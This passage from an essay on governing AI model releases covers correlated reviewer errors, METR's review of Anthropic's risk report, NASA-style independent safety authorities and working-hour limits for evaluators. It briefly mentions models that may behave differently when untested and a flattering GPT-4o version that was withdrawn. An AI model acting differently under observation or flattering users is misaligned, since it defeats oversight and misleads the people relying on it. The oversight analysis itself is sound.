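Most groups of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of all flaws are invisible in the material the company hands out, perhaps because a log is missing. Reviewers who rely on that material miss all of those flaws and one in eight of the others, so they still miss 30% overall.

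| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss a flaw |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Three who rely on the company's material | 20.2% |
| Two who rely on it, and one whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs | 6.4% |
| Three whose mistakes are all unrelated | 2.7% |

Even a hundred reviewers who relied on the company's material would miss a fifth of the flaws. Replacing one of three such reviewers with someone who gets evidence elsewhere cuts the risk of missing a flaw by about two-thirds, even though the new reviewer is no more accurate than the others.

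People can work separately and still make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided whether radar signals showed an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs hardly ever failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as unrelated failures would have produced.

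Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everyone, and students tended to name the same parts as difficult. In the early analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so hiring reviewers from a different organisation may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. If the hardest part of a safety judgment is working out how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, reviewers everywhere may get that part wrong.

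Results from fingerprint examiners are more encouraging. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested 72 professionals. When two prints came from the same finger, the examiners wrongly ruled out a match 8.8% of the time. The researchers estimated that a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would repeat 19% of these mistakes. That is about twice the rate expected if the two examiners' errors were unrelated, but the second examiner would still disagree with the first on the other 81%.

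Fingerprint examiners who unknowingly saw the same prints again about seven months later repeated 30% of their own mistakes. A second look by the same person therefore helped a lot, but less than a look by someone else. An AI evaluator who rechecks a finding the next morning will still remember the first answer, so rechecking may help less.

### Hiding the first answer

A second opinion is worth less if the reviewer already knows the first. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of this in firearms examination. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion, and the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status. The study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so it can't show which examiner was right when the two disagreed.

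It is hard to prove that knowing the first examiner's conclusion does harm, as one FBI error shows. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and held him for 14 days. Two other examiners had confirmed the match knowing what the first had concluded. A panel of experts called their work "tainted", according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. But the inspector general's own investigation found that bias in the confirmation did not clearly contribute to the error, according to the follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The inspector general still considered the risk of bias serious enough to recommend checks by examiners who don't know the first conclusion, and the FBI adopted these checks for the riskiest cases.

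An AI company could do something similar by giving reviewers the test results and asking for their own risk estimate before showing them its conclusion. The reviewers could then read the company's argument and explain any difference. This works only if the company brings them in before it announces its conclusion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The company and its reviewers have to decide who appoints the reviewers, what the reviewers may see, how long they have, whether they can stop the decision, and who publishes the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks, warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

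METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a well-documented example. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The METR review records how the work went:

- **March 6:** Anthropic gave a small group at METR a private document with some of the evidence behind the report. The group could discuss it with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel.
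- **March 25:** METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements.
- **April 14:** METR sent a draft of the whole review.
- **April 27:** METR sent two final versions. One covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.
- **May:** METR published both.

The private material included Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of how fast AI research was speeding up, and its staff survey questions. METR also used answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked during an earlier review. This access let METR check that Anthropic's public summaries generally matched the evidence behind them, which readers of the public report couldn't do.

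Besides weaknesses in the survey, METR found two gaps in the reasoning that more attacks on the model would not have revealed. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example if it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check it.

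Because of the review, Anthropic planned to correct its count of the survey answers and its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. But the review couldn't delay the release of Opus 4.6, which had been public since February. By the time METR finished, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. If METR had found a dangerous mistake, Anthropic could still have restricted Opus 4.6 or added safeguards, but people would already have been using it for more than two months.

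METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company's report, so its agreement supports the conclusion more than a second reading of the same survey would have.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it removed nothing from the review. METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so the veto evidently didn't prevent serious criticism. It's harder to know whether the veto softened any wording. Readers can't infer much about vetoes in general from one published review, because they never see the reviews that companies block. One term reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared.

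METR wants companies in future to control only the removal of sensitive details. It had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a METR post, those companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control".

### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, sets out terms for future outside reviews. They differ from METR's in several ways.

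| | METR's review, spring 2026 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What can they see? | The public report and selected private evidence | The full report, except where legal reasons prevent it |
| How long do they have? | 52 days from first documents to final versions | 30 days |
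| Can they stop a release? | No | No |
| Who publishes? | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | The reviewers, leaving out confidential information |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. It gained the power to approve reviewers on April 29, according to Anthropic (2026), two days after METR sent its final versions. Reviewers also can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

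The timing is still a problem. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, so their work may well begin after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

A full outside review is required only if the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and if it wrongly decides that the model hasn't, nobody has to check that decision.

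The Trust can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't requested one for the August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that the risk reports make Anthropic more transparent but still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

### Giving reviewers the power to stop a launch

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. According to the list of duties reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could waive a technical standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

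Before both shuttle disasters, the people trying to keep to the schedule could also decide that a warning sign was acceptable. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA had safety staff throughout, but the Challenger commission found that they lacked resources, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia board found only the remains of a once robust safety programme.

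At an AI company, such an authority would decide whether an unexplained file deletion was an anomaly, and only it could raise a risk limit before a launch. It would need its own budget and a manager who wasn't responsible for the release. It would also have little reason to worry about the harm a delay could do, so the product team should be able to explain that harm to it in writing.

NASA created the authority, and the task group that checked NASA's progress found that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a report carried by SpaceRef. But a new office doesn't guarantee better decisions by the people around it. Some members of the group wrote separately, in comments SpaceRef also published, that poor leadership and management had made the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary.

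The shuttle's 22 later flights without another disaster are weak evidence that the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If that rate had not improved, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

### Depending on the company's goodwill

NASA's authority had a formal role in every launch. But an outside AI evaluator usually depends on the goodwill that Lawrence Chan described to Axios, and a company that dislikes a review can invite a different evaluator next time.

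Even an honest reviewer may have a good reason to soften a criticism. If the reviewer loses access, nobody competent may examine the next model, which might do more harm than a mild sentence in this year's report. Readers can't tell whether a reviewer has softened a criticism for this reason.

Anthropic's policy addresses the problem in part by ruling out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But a reviewer with other income can still lose access. A contract covering the next several models would help, as would letting an outside body choose the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, proposing continuing checks of a company's systems and practices, with secure access to private information.

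### Signs that a review is failing

A company may bring in reviewers after it has already decided to release a model. The clearest sign is that it has announced the launch date and asks only for comments on the report. The reviewers can ask what finding would change the decision, and if nobody can name one, they should say in their review that it had no bearing on the release. Their work may still improve the next decision if the company applies their corrections to the next model.

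Findings may also have no one responsible for acting on them. According to the review from NDU Press, the US Federal Aviation Administration's red team warned of serious security weaknesses before the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the agency didn't act on the warnings. In the Mayfield case, Spanish police told the FBI in April 2004 that the fingerprint didn't match. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May without re-examining the print.

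Every finding should have a named person who must answer it by a set date, and the record should show whether the finding blocks the release. METR labels its criticisms as minor, significant or critical, where "critical" means serious enough that METR disagrees with the main conclusion. A company could promise in advance not to release a model while a critical finding remains unanswered.

Some red teams exist mainly for show. The company may forbid them to question its main assumption, or send their findings to the communications department instead of the person deciding on the release. A team that never objects is also suspicious, but it takes many reviews to be sure. If one safety argument in ten has a serious flaw and the red team catches 70% of them, it should object about 7% of the time. Even so, it would have a 23% chance of finding nothing in its first 20 reviews, and about a 5% chance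 in 40.

A faster check is to give reviewers an old safety argument in which the company has planted 20 mistakes. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test could make the reviewers look better than they are, but it also shows whether they miss the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss six and their errors are unrelated, there should usually be at most one mistake that all three miss. If all three miss the same five, the company needs a reviewer with different data or training, because a fourth with the same background would probably miss those five too.

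## Working hours, rest and rules for delay

Forecast records, structured meetings and outside reviewers can correct a poor judgment. A company can also limit people's working hours before they make a judgment, or make them wait before they act on it. Nuclear plants and airlines already work under such limits, and hospitals have tested theirs in large trials.

### Limits in nuclear plants and airlines

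US nuclear plants have to limit the hours of people in certain jobs, including operators, maintenance workers and guards. *§ 26.205 Work hours*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets these limits:

- at most 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days
- at least 10 hours off between shifts (8 when a crew is changing schedules), and 34 hours off in a row in any nine days
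- either a minimum number of days off or an average of no more than 54 hours a week, over a period of up to six weeks

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), limits passenger airline pilots to 60 hours of flight duty in any week and 190 in any four weeks. Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours free of duty in the week before a flight duty period starts. The text of the rule, as the pilots' union ALPA reproduces it, forbids an airline to assign work during a required rest period and forbids a pilot to accept it. Pilots therefore can't volunteer to skip required rest, whereas many of the AI researchers who work 80 to 100 hours a week say they do so by choice.

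Someone who spread a 90-hour week evenly over seven days would reach the nuclear limit on the sixth day. Some of the managers in the conference before the Challenger launch had been working for almost 20 hours and would have been over the daily limit before the conference began.

The evidence for having a limit is stronger than the evidence for these particular numbers. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review of several industries, which found that the risk of an accident was about twice as high around the 12th hour of work as at the eighth. The nuclear rule allows 16 hours. The 54-hour average shouldn't be read as the point where judgment starts to fail. The nuclear industry's trade body proposed it as an alternative to minimum days off, according to the Federal Register (2011). The trade body wanted to average the hours over three months, but the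 rule allows six weeks at most.

The closest thing to a release sprint at a nuclear plant is an outage, when the reactor is shut down. For the first 60 days, the plant doesn't have to meet the 54-hour average, but operators must still have three days off in every 15, and the daily and weekly limits apply.

The rule leaves out engineers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that a second engineer has to check their calculations independently and a third person has to approve them, so others have a chance to catch a tired engineer's mistake. An AI evaluator's work is more like an engineer's than an operator's. A company could use this as an argument against limiting evaluators' hours, but only if their checker is independent and rested, and in a sprint the checker may be as tired as the evaluator.

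### What happened when hospitals shortened shifts

In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) compared two work schedules for interns, or first-year doctors, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, interns worked up to 34 hours at a stretch. On the new schedule, they worked at most about 16 hours at a stretch, which cut their week by nearly 20 hours and gave them almost an hour more sleep a day.

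Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the old schedule and 100.1 on the new one. Serious diagnostic errors, the kind most like a mistaken safety judgment, fell from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days, although these rates are based on only 24 errors and three errors. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients came to harm. Staff caught more than half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient.

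Two larger trials then found that looser rules did patients no detectable harm. Both let some training programmes schedule longer shifts while others kept the standard limits, and both capped the average week at 80 hours for everyone. In the FIRST trial, which covered 117 surgical programmes, 9.1% of patients in the flexible programmes died or had serious complications, compared with 9.0% in the standard ones. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports on the iCOMPARE trial, which covered 63 internal medicine programmes. In its flexible programmes, 12.5% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 12.6% the year before, according to HealthDay News (2019).

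These trials provide little evidence on whether tired doctors work as well as rested ones, because the looser rules hardly made the doctors more tired. Interns in iCOMPARE slept about seven hours a day, and those with longer shifts slept no less, Penn Medicine reports. Surgical residents in FIRST used the extra flexibility only once or twice a month, according to a 2025 review by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*.

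In the ROSTERS trial, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*) compared two schedules in six children's intensive care units. Without shifts of 24 hours or more, residents slept about four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness. But they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the schedule with long shifts, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Without the long shifts, errors rose at three hospitals, fell at one and stayed about the same at two.

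### Handovers and workload

With shorter shifts, doctors hand over patients more often, and information can be lost each time. In FIRST, 46% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over a patient with an active problem, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. But handovers probably don't explain the ROSTERS result, because they increased at all six hospitals, including the one where errors fell. They had also increased in the 2004 trial.

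Workload is a more likely explanation. In 2004, the hospital added a fourth intern to each team of three when it shortened the shifts, but in ROSTERS the number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. When the researchers adjusted for workload, the short shifts appeared to reduce errors by 46%. However, the estimate changed with how they grouped the workloads. Using four groups gave a reduction of 26%, and using three gave an increase of 32%. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

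Lark and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found no clear effect of the hour rules on deaths or readmissions. They report reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week is associated with worse outcomes, but continuing disagreement about 24-hour shifts. The review isn't a neutral source, because the body that sets the rules commissioned it and one of the reviewers led FIRST. But the ROSTERS result is hard to dismiss, because the researchers had argued for shorter shifts for years and published it even though it went against their position.

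An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. Five evaluators working 80 hours a week do 400 hours of testing a week, but only 270 if the company caps them at 54 hours each. With the same list of tests and the same deadline, they would have to do 48% more work per hour, which is more than the 31% rise in patients per resident in ROSTERS. To avoid this, the company would need seven or eight evaluators, or three weeks of testing instead of two. Otherwise it should drop about a third of the tests and say so in the release record.

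Handovers should be less of a problem for evaluators, because a model waiting for release doesn't need constant care as a patient does, and the same person can often pick up the work the next morning. But someone has to take over when a test runs overnight. The Boston hospital scheduled an hour's overlap for handovers, and the night intern still often didn't know important details. The nuclear rule lets plants exclude shift handovers from the hours they count, so workers don't have to cut them short to stay within the limit.

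### Who may sign

A company could forbid anyone from giving final approval after a night without sleep. The experiments on tired people suggest that a signer's assurance that they feel fine is unreliable, and with this rule nobody needs to ask for it. The rule would cause very little disruption if the company names a deputy before the sprint starts.

The rule would allow someone to sign after ten nights of five hours' sleep, even though the evidence that people miss their own errors is stronger for several short nights than for one sleepless night. The company could also adopt the nuclear limits, which would exclude anyone who has worked more than 16 of the past 24 hours or 72 hours in the past week. Hours are easier to check than sleep, but a limit on hours would miss a parent whose newborn keeps them awake, so any signer should be able to pass the decision to the deputy without giving a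 reason. An excluded person may know the model best, and they can still present the evidence and argue for a decision.

A second rule would require another signature from someone who wasn't in the sprint. This person is more likely to be rested and has less invested in the launch. But they also know less about the work and may approve whatever they're given.

A second signature can make the first signer careless. Suppose one signer working alone misses 20% of serious flaws, and a second signer with a few hours to read catches a quarter of those. Together they miss 15%. But if the first signer relaxes because somebody else will check, and now misses 27%, together they miss about 20%, which is no better than one careful signer alone. The second signer therefore needs time to examine the test records, not just the summary, and the power to hold the release without anyone else's agreement.

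### What a night's wait is worth

Suppose a team is about to release a model with a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. Waiting until the next day costs 0.1 and lowers the chance to 3%, because a rested person catches one dangerous release in four and the company fixes it. Then:

- *release tonight: 4% × 100 = 4*
- *wait a day: 3% × 100 + 0.1 = 3.1*

The wait saves 0.9 on average. It stops paying when the improvement is worth no more than the delay:

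*fall in risk × 100 = 0.1, so fall in risk = 0.1 percentage points*

The break-even point is therefore a fall from 4% to 3.9% in the chance of a dangerous release. The fall to 3% is an assumption, but the wait would be worthwhile even if it prevented only slightly more than one in 40 dangerous releases.

False alarms reduce the saving a little. If the fresh look also makes the team hold back one harmless release in ten for another week, that adds about 0.07 to the average cost. Waiting a second night may not be worthwhile. If it lowers the risk only from 3% to 2.95%, it saves 0.05 and costs 0.1. The calculation justifies the wait but doesn't justify releasing afterwards, because a 3% risk would still be too high for a company whose cost-loss limit is 2%.

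Waiting overnight makes most sense before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it can't undo the harm the model has already done. The rule should never delay stopping a test or switching off a model, since the company can usually restart either the next morning.

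The main practical danger is that the team will spend the night running more tests. It would help to stop all changes at noon on Thursday, send people home and sign on Friday morning.

### Delays written down in advance

A team can also decide before a sprint what will trigger a delay. For example, it could agree that if the planned search for hacking ability is unfinished at noon on Thursday, the release moves back by a week. Then nobody has to ask for a delay when executives are impatient, and anyone who wants to keep the original date has to argue for an exception.

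A condition for delaying a release may miss a danger that nobody foresaw, or delay the release over something trivial. It can also discourage testing, because someone who wants to release may skip a test if a bad result would cause a delay. A condition that delays the release when a test is missing avoids this problem, so a team should have at least one.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe security alerts already works this way, and Anthropic ties some of its safeguards to capability thresholds. These rules depend on what a model does or can do, but a company could write a similar rule about its staff, such as "The release waits a day if either signer has worked more than 72 hours this week."

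### If rivals won't wait

A company may lose customers to rivals that release without waiting, which is a reason to assume a higher cost for the delay. But if a night's wait lowers the risk by one percentage point, it is worthwhile at any cost up to 1 unit, ten times the cost assumed above.

A more serious version of the objection is that a rival's model may do the same harm anyway. If it would do so half the time, the company's decision affects only half of the loss, so waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 1. After subtracting the 0.1 lost to the delay, waiting still saves 0.4.

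The objection is much stronger against a pause of several months than against a pause of one night. Waiting one night before each of the 12 OpenAI launches that David Robinson worked on would have added at most 12 days of delay over three and a half years, and less if the company had scheduled the night from the start.

Limits on hours could be a bigger disadvantage in a race, because they apply every week. But the nuclear rule covers only some plant workers, and an AI company could likewise start with the few people who evaluate models and approve releases.

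### Exceptions

A nuclear plant can waive a worker's hour limits, but a rival's success wouldn't justify it. Under *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* in the eCFR, a senior manager or shift manager has to decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor then has to assess the worker face to face within the four hours before the extra work begins, and consider their hours over at least the past 14 days. The plant has to record the reason, the task and the time allowed. As far as practicable, it should use waivers only for circumstances it couldn't reasonably have controlled, which would rule out a launch date that a company chose months ago.

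The limits don't apply during a declared emergency, but the plant has to define in advance what counts as one. The exception for airlines is narrower. On certain emergency and government flights, the FAA lets the pilot exceed the limits only as far as necessary to reach the closest place where the crew can rest or another crew can take over.

An exception for an AI release makes sense if serious harm is already happening or will happen by a known date, a specific action would reduce it, and no rested person can take that action in time. This fits the earlier argument that people should give up sleep only for short emergencies with a known remedy. Suppose criminals are shutting down hospitals through a software flaw, and a new model can find the fix. If waiting a night would cause a loss of 5 instead of 0.1, waiting to lower the risk by one point would lose 4 on average. The exception would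 only allow giving the model to the hospitals' security staff, not releasing it to the public.

Before the sprint, the company should name the person who will decide whether to grant the exception. That person should have slept and not be responsible for the launch date, which rules out the tired evaluator and the product lead. The approval should cover one action and expire within hours.

Outsiders can help keep exceptions rare. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nuclear plants that wanted relief from the hour limits had to ask their regulator, the NRC, which was prepared to grant it temporarily if they managed fatigue in other ways. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed a standing exception for events that force staff to stay on site. It would let plants use alternative controls for up to 60 days without repeatedly requesting waivers, according to the law firm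 Pillsbury. The NRC also proposed that plants stop sending it annual fatigue reports, to reduce their paperwork. Without those reports, outsiders would probably find it harder to notice if exceptions became routine.

The current rule also requires plants to review their records every year, including the hours of anyone who received more than one waiver, and to check whether they have enough staff. An AI company could do the same after every few launches. If most of those launches needed an exception, the company has too few evaluators or sets its launch dates too early.
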